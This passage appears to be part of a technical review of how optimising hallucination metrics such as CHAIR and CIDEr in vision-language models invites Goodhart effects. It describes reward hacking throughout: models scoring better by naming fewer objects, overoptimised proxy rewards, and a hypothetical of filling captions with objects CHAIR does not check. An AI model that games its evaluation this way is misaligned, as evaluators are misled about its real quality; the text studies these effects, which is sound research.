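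Publication is the last filter and the hardest to observe. Researchers try many variants and write up those that beat earlier work on the usual benchmarks, although the best of many noisy scores is partly due to luck. In the CHAIR-DPO paper's comparison of methods applied to LLaVA-1.5-7B, the best method depends on the metric. CHAIR-DPO has the lowest AMBER CHAIR, at 3.0%. REVERSE, which trains a model to catch and rewrite its own doubtful phrases, has the smallest share of descriptions with any invented object (Hal), at 10.2% against CHAIR-DPO's 14.7%, but it covers only 26.9% of the objects in the images. MFPO, another form of preference training, has a CHAIR of 4.1% and covers 55.7% of the objects, compared with the original model's 51.7%. A group that picks its method by CHAIR or Hal would pass over MFPO, the only one of the three that both reduced false mentions and increased coverage.

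## Why a measure weakens once it is optimised

Picking a method by its CHAIR score alone is a small example of a problem long known in economics. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity will "tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people who use it for control. Most people now know Goodhart's law in a later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, credit that version to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

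Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply Goodhart's law to multimodal benchmarks in *What We are Missing in Multimodal LLM Evaluation?* They argue that models keep setting record scores without becoming correspondingly more useful, but they offer no measurements of their own.

Neither wording explains why the regularity collapses. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four mechanisms, which often occur together. They warn that their categories do not match what Goodhart originally discussed.

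Regressional Goodhart occurs because scores are noisy, so selecting for a high score selects partly for quality and partly for luck. If a developer scores twenty checkpoints of a captioning model and keeps the best, some of that checkpoint's lead will come from having been tested on easier images.

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the score into a range where its old relation to quality no longer holds. Among ordinary captions, the one with fewer invented objects is usually better. This fails at the extreme, where a caption can avoid invented objects by naming almost nothing that could be wrong. A MOCHa variant, for example, produced the caption "a painting of some items".

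Causal Goodhart occurs when someone intervenes on something that correlates with quality but does not cause it. Suppose that models with better vision answer "no" more often when asked about absent objects. Their better vision causes those answers, so a developer who trains another model to say "no" will raise its score without improving its vision.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with different goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money. The owner of a benchmark wants faithful descriptions, while a company that submits a model may want a high rank. CHAIR checks only 80 classes of object, so a company that knows the list could train its model to fill descriptions with objects outside it, such as lamp posts and curtains.

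### How much of a high score is luck

The regressional case has an exact solution under simple assumptions. Write *S* for the score, *Q* for true quality and *N* for noise, so that *S* = *Q* + *N*. Assume that *Q* and *N* are independent, that both follow a normal (Gaussian, or bell-shaped) distribution, and that the noise averages zero. The best estimate of *Q* from *S* is then a straight line, whose slope is the covariance of the two divided by the variance of *S*:

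$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(Q,S)}{\mathrm{Var}(S)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Cov}(Q,N)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q+N)} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(N)}$$

The term Cov(*Q*, *N*) vanishes because quality and noise are independent. With μ for average quality, the expected quality of something that scored *s* is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S=s] = \mu + (s-\mu)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q)+\mathrm{Var}(N)}$$

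For the twenty checkpoints, quality is the percentage of captions without an invented object that each would achieve on unlimited images. Suppose quality averages 50% across checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 3 points and so a variance of 9. The developer tests each checkpoint on its own random sample of 500 images. For a rate near 50%, this sampling adds a variance of 50 × 50 / 500 = 5. The fraction of the variance in scores that comes from quality is therefore 9/14, or 0.64.

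The best of twenty draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The scores have a standard deviation of √14, or 3.74 points, so the winner will score about 57.0%, an apparent gain of 7.0 points. Its true rate will be about 54.5%, so the actual gain will be about 4.5 points.

Checkpoints from late in training differ less from one another. If their true rates have a standard deviation of only 1 point, the fraction of the apparent gain that is real drops to 1/6, so an apparent gain of 4.6 points reflects a real gain of 0.8. Testing on 5,000 images instead of 500 would raise the real gain to 1.5 points, because the developer would pick the right checkpoint more often. Using the same images for every checkpoint also helps, since a hard image then affects all of them.

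Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes it as what seems the easiest kind to beat, by applying Bayes' rule. Both can be right, because a developer who multiplies the winner's lead by 0.64 has an unbiased forecast but still does not know which checkpoint scored well by luck.

Under these assumptions a higher score always means higher expected quality, so selecting on it is wasteful but never harmful. This result depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) also models the score as the sum of goal and error, but gives the error a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, which makes huge errors much more common. The correlation between score and goal then turns negative among the top scores, because an extreme score is more likely to come from a huge error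 than from exceptional quality.

For hallucination metrics, independence is probably the weaker assumption. CHAIR's errors are systematic. It ignores the lamp post in every caption, so more test images will not average the error away, and a model can learn to exploit it during training. Systematic errors are not always harmful, though. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is always too high by the same constant. It still ranks every pair of answers correctly, so selecting on it works as well as selecting on the true score. An error matters when it favours a behaviour that optimisation can increase.

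### The overoptimisation curves

Researchers had often seen models over-optimise a learned reward, but measuring the effect takes many human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score, the "gold" reward, as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of text answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these pairs. Finally, they optimised language models against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

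They used reinforcement learning and also best-of-*n* sampling, in which the model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks one. To measure how far the model had moved from its starting point, they took the square root of the KL divergence and called it *d*. The gold reward followed a different curve for each method:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

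Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. α sets how much true reward the model initially gains per unit of distance, and β sets how quickly that gain shrinks. The best-of-*n* curve rises, peaks at *d* = α/2β and then falls. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at *d* = 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers. The whole gain is gone by *d* = 4, which would take about 24 million answers to reach. The proxy score rises throughout.

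The team chose the best-of-*n* formula using data with up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then successfully predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they stayed reliable under more optimisation.

One of their examples is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 with the proxy and 0.48 with the gold model. Of 100 answers, it was a description of a tornado, which scored 0.90 with the proxy and −0.34 with the gold model. Gold scores on single questions are erratic (at 30,000 answers the score was back up to 0.55), and the smooth curve appears only in averages.

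Gao and colleagues link α to regressional Goodhart and β mostly to the extremal kind. Pure regressional noise of the sort derived above could never make the gold score fall. They attribute the decline to optimisation producing answers unlike any the proxy was trained on.

They also found that a KL penalty acted like stopping training early. It kept the model from going past the peak but did not raise the true reward available at a given distance from the starting model, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. The experiments covered only text and used another model as the gold standard, so they did not measure the gap between such a model and what people want.

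DPO shows the same pattern, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and related methods, using GPT-4's preferences as the ground truth. The formula described the results well, although a simple quadratic in *d* did about as well. Correcting the objective for answer length did not remove the overoptimisation.

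The newest version of the law adds the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\; K)}$$

where *M* is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and *K* is the KL divergence that training may use. If *K* is much smaller than log *M*, the model has not moved far enough to use what the comparisons contain. If it is much larger, the extra movement brings no further gain and risks overoptimisation.

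They tested the dependence on *M* with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log *M* explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, compared with 57.1% for growth in proportion to *M*. Plain log *M* explained 99.0%, so the two logarithmic forms fit almost equally well. Returns diminish steeply under both. By the simplest reading of the square-root formula, 500 times as many comparisons raise the best gain by only about 40%.

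Those comparisons came from the gold standard, whereas the 70,000 preference pairs used to train CHAIR-DPO came from CHAIR. Adding more of these pairs would teach a model to fit CHAIR more closely, including its errors.

### When an imperfect reward still helps

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* argues that optimising against an imperfect proxy does not always make true reward rise and then fall. It cites a 2025 analysis in which, depending on the conditions, true reward can improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) comes close to saying that every imperfect proxy leads to a rise and fall. It holds that optimisation "systematically forces" a model towards whatever the evaluator cannot detect.

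*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no change to a model can raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. The paper proves that, over all policies that involve chance, as language models do, this essentially requires one of the two rewards to be constant. Nearly every useful proxy is therefore hackable in principle, although the proof does not establish whether training will actually produce a hack.

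Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make a stronger claim, that reward hacking is a "structural equilibrium" rather than a bug that engineers can fix. Their model comes from the economics of employment contracts. Quality has several dimensions, the evaluation covers only some of them, and the system has limited effort to divide. Let *w* be how much the designer values a dimension, *r* how much the evaluation rewards it, and λ how strongly the evaluation, as opposed to the designer's real aims, drives behaviour. The ratio of effective weight to true weight is

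$$D = \lambda\,\frac{r}{w} + (1-\lambda) \;\text{ if measured,} \qquad D = 1-\lambda \;\text{ if not}$$

An unmeasured dimension always has the lowest ratio, so it receives less effort than the ideal division would give it.

Suppose a description has three equally valuable qualities: correct objects, correct colours and completeness. The reward covers only the objects, with *r* = *w*, and λ is 0.5. The ratios are then 1, 0.5 and 0.5. If each quality grows with the square root of the effort spent on it, objects get two thirds of the effort and the other two qualities get a sixth each. The ideal split is a third each, so total quality is about 6% below the ideal.

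The proof compares the outcome with a perfect allocation, not with the model before training, so it does not show that training on object accuracy makes a model worse at colours than it was. Wang and Huang also acknowledge that the distortion shrinks when dimensions share skills. Objects and colours seem likely to share skills, since better visual perception would help with both. Wang and Huang leave experiments to future work.

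Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, look at the training process itself. In their simplest setting, the logit of an answer (the quantity that determines its probability) changes at a rate equal to

$$\text{probability of the answer} \times (\text{its reward} - \text{the average reward})$$

Two kinds of reward error are therefore usually harmless. A wrong reward hardly matters if the model almost never produces the answer that receives it. Unless the answer is actually the best one, a wrong reward that is still below average also hardly matters, because training will make the answer less likely anyway.

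Some errors in the reward can even help training. If a model already writes a mediocre answer often, training can make that answer so probable that progress stalls. In one simulation, the best answer had a reward of 1, a common mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The model first settled on the mediocre answer. When that answer was wrongly given −1 too, the model learned the best one without stalling.

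A reward that unfairly penalised a true but vague caption, such as "A woman outdoors", might help a captioning model in the same way. CHAIR has the opposite fault, since it gives that caption a perfect score.

The theorem covers a greatly simplified model with a single prompt and exact gradients. Shang and colleagues also trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with 13 reward models. They compared how accurately each reward model ranked answers with how much it improved the language model, as scored by another reward model. The correlation was always below 0.4 and sometimes negative, even for accuracy measures they had designed to ignore harmless errors. Similarly, even if CHAIR usually agrees with people about which of two captions is better, training on it may not help.

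Average quality can also hide the damage done by optimisation. *CriticHack* (2026) trained robot policies in simulation with rewards from a visual model, and found cases where task success rose while one kind of mistake became more common. A curve of overall success, like the one Gao and colleagues plotted, would not have shown the increase in that mistake. A similar case had appeared in image captioning years earlier.

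### Captioning models trained on CIDEr

CIDEr scores a caption by how many words and short phrases it shares with captions that people wrote for the same image, and gives more weight to rarer phrases. By 2018, researchers commonly trained captioning models in two stages. In the first, the model learned to predict the next word of the human captions. The second, called self-critical training, was reinforcement learning with CIDEr as the reward.

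Rohrbach and colleagues compared five models after each stage. The first number in each cell is from before the CIDEr training and the second from after it.

| Model | CIDEr | CHAIR-s (%) | CHAIR-i (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7 → 17.7 | 12.6 → 12.9 |
| FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4 → 14.4 | 11.0 → 10.1 |
| Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8 → 12.2 | 7.9 → 8.4 |
| TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4 → 13.6 | 6.1 → 8.8 |
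| TopDown-BB | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3 → 10.4 | 5.9 → 6.9 |

CIDEr scores improved for all five models. The share of captions with an invented object rose for three, stayed the same for LRCN and fell for FC. TopDown changed the most: its CIDEr score rose by 9%, and the number of its captions with an invented object rose by 62%.

Part of this may come from generating the captions with beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial captions at each step. Without beam search, Att2In's CHAIR-s after CIDEr training was 10.8%, the same as before training.

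*Let there be a clock on the beach* (Biten, Gomez and Karatzas, 2021) repeated the comparison without beam search. UpDown has the same design as TopDown-BB, and AoA is a newer model. The versions marked "with labels" also receive the names of the objects in the image as input. At test time, an object detector supplies these names.

| Model | CIDEr | CHAIR-s (%) | CHAIR-i (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UpDown | 108.4 → 121.5 | 10.1 → 11.9 | 6.9 → 7.7 |
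| AoA | 111.0 → 127.2 | 9.1 → 9.6 | 6.2 → 6.1 |
| UpDown with labels | 112.7 → 124.7 | 6.4 → 5.9 | 4.1 → 3.7 |
| AoA with labels | 110.0 → 119.6 | 7.1 → 7.8 | 4.4 → 4.8 |

Biten and colleagues conclude that self-critical training makes models hallucinate more. Their results support this clearly for UpDown but only weakly for AoA, and UpDown with labels hallucinated less after the training. Across both papers, CIDEr rose in all nine comparisons but CHAIR-s fell in only two, so at the least, a higher CIDEr did not indicate fewer invented objects.

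Word overlap rewards a good guess. Suppose, for illustration, that people mention a bench in 30% of the photographs that resemble a given one. If adding "bench" to a caption gains 0.30 points when the human captions contain the word and loses 0.05 when they do not, the guess gains 0.3 × 0.30 − 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.055 points on average. A model trained on this reward should name the bench even though it will be wrong 70% of the time. The penalty for a wrong guess is small because the rest of the caption still matches.

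For the photograph of the woman on the phone, for example, the caption with the invented bench has a CIDEr score of 87, while the correct caption without it has 54. To test the effect more directly, Rohrbach and colleagues blocked TopDown from naming any absent object. For one image, this changed "A cat is sitting on a bed in a room" to "A bed with a blanket and a pillow on it". The image contained no cat, but the change lowered the CIDEr score from 69.7 to 52.5.

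Invented objects tend to fit the rest of the scene, so they are the guesses most likely to match a human caption by chance. Across individual captions, the correlation between CIDEr and the absence of invented objects was only 0.26 for FC and 0.19 for TopDown.

After one model learned to write captions that a second network could not tell from human ones, its CIDEr dropped from 100.4 to 79.3, while its CHAIR-s improved from 10.7% to 8.2%. People rated the captions about as good as before, so much of the drop in CIDEr did not matter to them.

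Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR to complement CIDEr by exposing errors that CIDEr did not detect. Adding 1 − CHAIR-s to CIDEr raised the correlation with human ratings from 0.28 to 0.32. They also argued that image relevance should guide the training of captioning models, and suggested exploring metrics that also count missed objects. Developers later followed the first suggestion with methods such as CHAIR-DPO, which use CHAIR in training even though it does not count missed objects.

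## Lower hallucination scores from saying less

CHAIR doesn't count the objects that a caption leaves out, so a model can improve its score by naming only the objects it rates most probable. Suppose a model describing a street photograph gives a woman a 0.98 probability of being in the picture, a cell phone 0.95, a handbag 0.90, a chair 0.70 and a bench 0.50. Suppose also that these probabilities are accurate, so that objects given a probability of 0.70 are there 70% of the time. The table shows what happens as the model names more of the objects, starting with the most probable.

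| Objects named | Expected CHAIR-i | Expected CHAIR-s | Expected correct mentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.98 |
| and cell phone | 0.035 | 0.069 | 1.93 |
| and handbag | 0.057 | 0.162 | 2.83 |
| and chair | 0.118 | 0.413 | 3.53 |
| and bench | 0.194 | 0.707 | 4.03 |

Expected CHAIR-i is the average probability that each named object is absent. For the caption that names all five objects, it is (0.02 + 0.05 + 0.10 + 0.30 + 0.50) / 5 = 0.194. The CHAIR-s column also assumes that the objects appear independently of one another. The caption that names all five contains about four times as many real objects as the shortest one, and its CHAIR-i is almost ten times as high.

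In general, if a caption names *n* objects and has an expected CHAIR-i of *c*, adding an object with probability *p* changes it to

$$\frac{nc + (1-p)}{n+1}$$

Naming another object raises the expected CHAIR-i above its current value, *c*, whenever that object is more likely to be wrong than the average object so far. A model that names objects from most to least confident therefore cannot lower its expected CHAIR-i by naming more.

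A model with better vision would assign different probabilities to the objects in the same photograph, perhaps 0.97 to the chair and 0.03 to the bench. It could name the first four objects with a CHAIR-i of 0.05 and 3.80 correct mentions. But the original model would get a lower CHAIR-i of 0.035 by stopping after the cell phone, so CHAIR would rank the model with worse vision higher.

### Learning when to stop

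A model ends its answer by producing an end-of-sequence token, which competes with every ordinary word at each step. In *Less is More*, Yue, Zhang and Jin (2024) traced some hallucinations to how models learn to use this token. In ordinary training, the model learns to predict the next token of a reference description, so wherever the description continues, training makes stopping less likely. If the description includes small details that the model cannot make out, the model learns to keep writing after it has described everything it can see.

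They left the end token out of the training calculation wherever the reference continued, so training no longer discouraged stopping. LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions became 24% shorter. Its CHAIR-s fell from 50.0% to 36.8%, and its recall, or coverage (the share of real objects mentioned), fell from 77.1% to 74.3%. Cutting the descriptions off, or making the end token more probable as they grew, gave a worse trade-off between hallucination and recall.

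The effect on recall varied between models. MiniGPT-v2's descriptions became 29% shorter with no loss of recall, while the first LLaVA's recall dropped from 64.8% to 57.1%. Yue and colleagues considered the loss in LLaVA-1.5 a good compromise because the model guessed less. Many users would agree, but a model can guess less without any improvement in its vision.

### Six methods that change decoding

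Many later methods leave the model's weights unchanged and alter how it chooses each token. *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?* (Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) tested six of these methods on three open 7-billion-parameter models. VCD and M3ID favour words whose probability depends on the image, AGLA and CAAC adjust the model's attention to parts of the image, and CEI and AFTER change its internal activations. Each cell in the table gives CHAIR-s, then recall, both as percentages, on 500 MSCOCO images.

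| Method | LLaVA-NeXT | LLaVA-1.5 | InstructBLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0 / 64.7 | 46.6 / 79.6 | 50.8 / 75.7 |
| VCD | 42.6 / 69.9 | 53.8 / 80.0 | 59.2 / 74.8 |
| M3ID | 40.8 / 65.2 | 56.2 / 82.2 | 69.8 / 74.0 |
| CAAC | 30.0 / 64.8 | 38.2 / 74.4 | 38.6 / 72.8 |
| CEI | 30.6 / 64.5 | 31.0 / 68.6 | 30.4 / 69.2 |
| AGLA | 29.6 / 59.4 | 55.2 / 78.2 | 51.0 / 72.4 |
| AFTER | 25.8 / 62.9 | 39.6 / 76.5 | 30.6 / 69.4 |

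CHAIR-s fell in ten of the eighteen tests, and recall fell in nine of those ten. The exception was CAAC on LLaVA-NeXT, where recall rose by 0.1 points. CEI kept nearly all of its recall on that model, but both methods lost recall on the other two models. Their reductions in CHAIR-s on LLaVA-NeXT were small, at 15 captions out of 500 for CAAC and 12 for CEI. Both methods are earlier work by members of the same team.

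Across the seven rows for LLaVA-NeXT, CHAIR-s correlates with recall at 0.73. On AMBER, Hal (the share of descriptions with any invented object) correlates with coverage at 0.70. The same two correlations, calculated from the published figures, are 0.90 and 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5, and 0.79 and 0.20 for InstructBLIP. With seven points, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so the LLaVA-NeXT figures alone would be weak evidence. Part of the pattern also comes from VCD and M3ID, which were meant to reduce hallucination but increased it on all three models.

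The tests reported in *FADE* (2026) show the same trade-off. Of the existing methods, VISTA gave LLaVA-1.5 the lowest CHAIR-s, 19.2%, but cut the model's recall from 80.6% to 62.6%.

AFTER looks like an exception on AMBER, where it raised LLaVA-1.5's coverage from 48.7% to 51.4% while Hal fell slightly, from 31.3% to 30.3%. However, the version Fazli and colleagues ran used AMBER data to choose which attention heads to alter and to train a small extra network, so its AMBER score is not an independent test of the method.

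They also tested the models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions that a model should not be able to answer without the image. A model cannot raise its score on it by leaving things out. No method raised overall accuracy on more than one of the three models, and the changes ranged from a gain of 1.8 points to a loss of 3.7. Accuracy on fine-grained perception fell in 14 of 18 tests.

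These models start at only 32% to 34% on MMStar, where random guessing would give 25%, and each of its six categories has only 250 questions. AGLA raised LLaVA-1.5's score in mathematics by 6.4 points and lowered it in science by 10.4, but these changes may be largely noise. The results are good evidence that the methods bring no consistent improvement, and weaker evidence that they harm specific abilities.

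All three models date from 2023 or early 2024, and larger or newer ones may respond differently. Fazli and colleagues used each method's default settings and tested no methods that require training. They measured a correlation, which cannot show why recall and hallucination fell together.

### Shorter captions from selected attention heads

An attention head is a part of the model that controls how much each new token draws on different parts of the image and text. In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) looked for heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B that attended less to the image around mentions of invented objects than around mentions of real ones. They switched off candidates one at a time to see which affected the probability of the invented words, and kept 32 of the model's 1,024 heads.

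They intervened on these heads in two ways. First, they trained a small add-on to the heads with a form of DPO, using MSCOCO's human captions as the preferred examples and the model's own hallucinated captions as the rejected ones. Second, they lowered the probability of object words whenever the heads' attention to the image was low.

On 400 images, CHAIR-s fell from 37.0% to 23.0% and CHAIR-i from 15.6% to 9.6%. The average caption also shrank from 61.1 words to 29.6, and recall fell from 0.78 to 0.70. Some of this would be expected from the training data, because the human captions are short, so every pair tends to reward brevity.

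To check the effect of length, the team gave both versions the same limit of 64, 80 or 128 tokens. The original model's CHAIR-s rose with the limit, from 28.0% to 36.5% and then 51.3%, while the modified model's stayed between 21.5% and 23.0%. The relative reduction grew from 23% to 58%. The team takes this as evidence that cutting captions short does not explain the whole gain.

Sandhu and colleagues acknowledge, however, that a common limit does not make the captions equally long. At 64 tokens, the original model wrote 49.5 words on average and the modified one 27.9. The closest match in their results is between the original model at 64 tokens and the modified model at 128 tokens, where it averaged 43.7 words. In that comparison, CHAIR-s is 28.0% for the original model and 21.5% for the modified one, and CHAIR-i is 10.7% and 9.2%. Most of the headline improvement in CHAIR-i disappears,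 and the rest is within the margin of error for the original model's score.

Training the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce hallucination, so it matters which heads are trained. But the selected heads could be effective because they influence how much the model writes.

### Preference-trained models compared at equal recall

*Say Less, Hallucinate Less?* (Lee, 2026) applies a more precise control to four public versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that others had trained on preference pairs. RLAIF-V was trained on feedback from open AI models, CHAIR-DPO on CHAIR-i scores, CSR on its own ratings combined with scores from an image-text matching model, and HA-DPO on answers with hallucinations inserted.

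The control adds a constant to the score of the end-of-sequence token at every step, which makes the original, untrained model stop earlier. Lee raised the constant until the original model's recall matched that of a trained one, and then compared their CHAIR-i. The share of the improvement that early stopping can reproduce is

$$s = \frac{\text{original CHAIR-i} - \text{CHAIR-i after early stopping}}{\text{original CHAIR-i} - \text{trained model's CHAIR-i}}$$

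For RLAIF-V, CHAIR-i fell from 14.4% to 3.4% and recall from 80.5% to 68.4%. The original model had a CHAIR-i of about 7.6% when stopped at the same recall, so *s* is 61%. The table gives the results for 500 MSCOCO images, and its last column shows the calculation repeated on 500 others.

| Model | CHAIR-i (%) | Recall (%) | Different objects per caption | Words per caption | *s* (%) | *s*, second set (%) |
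|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.4 | 80.5 | 3.2 | 90 | | |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4 | 68.4 | 2.2 | 93 | 61 | 58 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9 | 65.1 | 2.1 | 78 | 77 | 61 |
| CSR | 5.5 | 66.0 | 2.2 | 75 | 86 | 74 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1 | 76.2 | 2.8 | 84 | unstable | unstable |

For three of the four models, more than half of the improvement in CHAIR-i can be achieved without training. HA-DPO's improvement was too small to estimate this share reliably. An F1 score that combined precision and recall over different objects did not improve significantly for any of the four models on either set of images, and CSR's score fell significantly on the second set.

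The rest of the improvement seems to come from training. At equal recall, RLAIF-V's CHAIR-i was 4.3 to 5.0 points below the original model's. RLAIF-V was also the only one of the four that strongly preferred real objects to invented ones in a way that depended on seeing the image. On AMBER, early stopping reproduced only 20% of RLAIF-V's gain, but 64% of CHAIR-DPO's and all of CSR's.

Measuring only caption length would have missed most of this effect. RLAIF-V writes slightly more words than the original model but names one object fewer per caption. When Lee matched the models by word count instead of recall, early stopping reproduced only 0% to 22% of the improvement for the same three models. A fixed-length control like the one in the attention-head study can therefore miss a model that writes as much as before about fewer things. *Entropy-Gated Dynamic Rectification for Object Hallucination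 in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) warns that a better CHAIR-s "can be bought by describing less", and reports word counts as a check. Its own method reduced CHAIR-s from 53% to 29% with captions only 9% shorter, but word counts don't show how many real objects the captions stopped mentioning.

Lowering the probability of the end token made the trained models RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR write more, but they recovered only 2% to 9% of their lost recall. About 95% of the added object mentions repeated objects already in the caption. The original model's captions named almost half of the real objects that these models missed.

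Lee then appended the objects that only the original model had named, if it had been confident enough about them. This brought recall to within one point of the original's, but more than half of the added objects were wrong. For CHAIR-DPO, the share of distinct objects that were invented rose from 7.6% back to 25.0%, compared with 26.9% for the original model. For RLAIF-V it rose to 21.6%, so that model kept more of its improvement.

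The study covers only one old model, one prompt and object errors. Early stopping reproduces the effect on the score, but it doesn't explain how training produced that effect, because the trained models mostly did not stop early.

### Claims of equal coverage

Some methods from 2026 do report fewer hallucinations with no loss of coverage. One is SIRA, from Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need External Tools to Mitigate Hallucinations?*. At each step, SIRA computes the next-token scores twice, once normally and once with the model's later layers unable to look at the image. It then combines them as

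$$z = (1+\alpha)\,z_{\text{full}} - \alpha\,z_{\text{masked}}$$

with α at 0.5. If "bench" remains likely even when the later layers cannot see the image, its probability probably comes from language habits, and the subtraction lowers it. A word that depends on the image gains.

On AMBER, SIRA reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's Hal from 33.7% to 21.6% and raised coverage from 50.7% to 53.7%. The gains were smaller for the newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose Hal fell from 23.6% to 20.2% while coverage rose from 47.2% to 47.8%. Qin and colleagues did not report recall for their CHAIR tests.

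A second method checks whether the image regions a model attends to match the object it is about to name. If they don't, the method masks those regions and generates the description again. If the object still appears, it applies an extra correction. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that this cut LLaVA-1.5-7B's Hal from 32.0% to 14.7% while coverage stayed at about 51%. Coverage also held steady for two other open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Shikra-7B.

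Saying less about the objects on AMBER's list cannot explain these results, which makes them better evidence than a low CHAIR score alone. The main doubt is whether other researchers would get the same results, since both equal-coverage claims so far rest on tests by the methods' inventors. VCD, the older method in the table of decoding methods, lowered LLaVA-1.5's Hal from 33.7% to 30.4% in Qin and colleagues' runs but raised it from 31.3% to 44.0% in Fazli and colleagues'. Decoding settings can evidently determine whether a method lowers or raises Hal.

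### Putting coverage in the reward

A developer who trains on a metric can remove the incentive to omit objects by also rewarding coverage. Nguyen and colleagues did this with their Object Consistency Score (OCS), which applies the F1 formula to the objects in a caption, with 1 − CHAIR-i as precision and coverage as recall.

They trained InstructBLIP, with a 7-billion-parameter language model, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. OCS gives a reward only once the caption is complete, so it gives little guidance about individual words. A KL penalty at every token gave more frequent feedback.

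The model's weights stayed frozen. Training adjusted only a "soft prompt" (a sequence of 20 learned vectors placed before the instruction) and a small component that PPO uses to predict rewards. Because the vision encoder did not change, any improvement had to come from better use of the information it already supplied.

To show why coverage was necessary, the team also trained a version with CHAIR alone as the reward. All figures are percentages on MSCOCO.

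| Reward | CHAIR-i | CHAIR-s | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 27.1 | 60.9 | 71.3 |
| CHAIR only | 6.3 | 14.4 | 20.6 |
| OCS | 6.8 | 17.8 | 70.2 |

The CHAIR-only model has the best CHAIR scores of the three, but it mentions only about a fifth of the objects in the images. It lost much more recall than CHAIR-DPO, although both trained on the same kind of signal. OCS achieved nearly the same CHAIR-i and kept almost all of the recall, though its captions still shrank from 110 tokens to 81 on average.

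Nguyen and colleagues report that hallucination fell by "up to 41%" on MSCOCO and by 29% on Visual Genome, whose images have more densely labelled objects. Both figures are percentage points. In the main comparison on MSCOCO, CHAIR-s fell from 59.1% to 17.8%, a relative reduction of 70%. On Visual Genome, the share of captions with an invented object fell from 72.0% to 43.0%, a relative reduction of 40%.

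The Visual Genome result is weaker evidence of transfer than it may seem, because the paper describes a separate reward for that dataset, computed from the dataset's annotations with the same protocol as the test. The paper also reports no recall for Visual Genome, where omissions would be easiest to miss.

When the team replaced MSCOCO's object labels in the reward with the output of an object detector, CHAIR-s still fell to 22.3%, so the method does not depend on the official labels. However, the detector recognises the same 80 classes, so neither reward discourages the model from leaving out a lamp post, and recall would not fall if it did. OCS also does not check counts. In one sample, the original model described a pair of zebras and the trained model described "several zebras", some standing on top of each other, and OCS gives both captions the same credit for the zebras. The results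 also come from a single training run per model.

### When F1 rewards guessing

F1 removes most of the reward for silence but creates an incentive in the opposite direction. Return to the five candidate objects from the start of this section, and suppose that the photograph contains exactly five real objects, whether or not they are the same ones. If the model names *k* objects and expects *T* of them to be real, then

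$$\text{expected } F_1 = \frac{2T}{k+5}$$

If the model names only the woman, F1 is 2 × 0.98 / 6 = 0.327. It rises to 0.551, 0.708 and 0.784 as the model adds the next three objects, and reaches its highest value, 2 × 4.03 / 10 = 0.806, when the model names all five. The bench has only an even chance of being there, so the model should leave it out under CHAIR, but F1 still favors including it.

The same formula shows when a further object is worth naming. With *G* real objects in the image, adding one with probability *q* improves the score if

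$$\frac{2(T+q)}{k+1+G} > \frac{2T}{k+G} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{T}{k+G} = \frac{F_1}{2}$$

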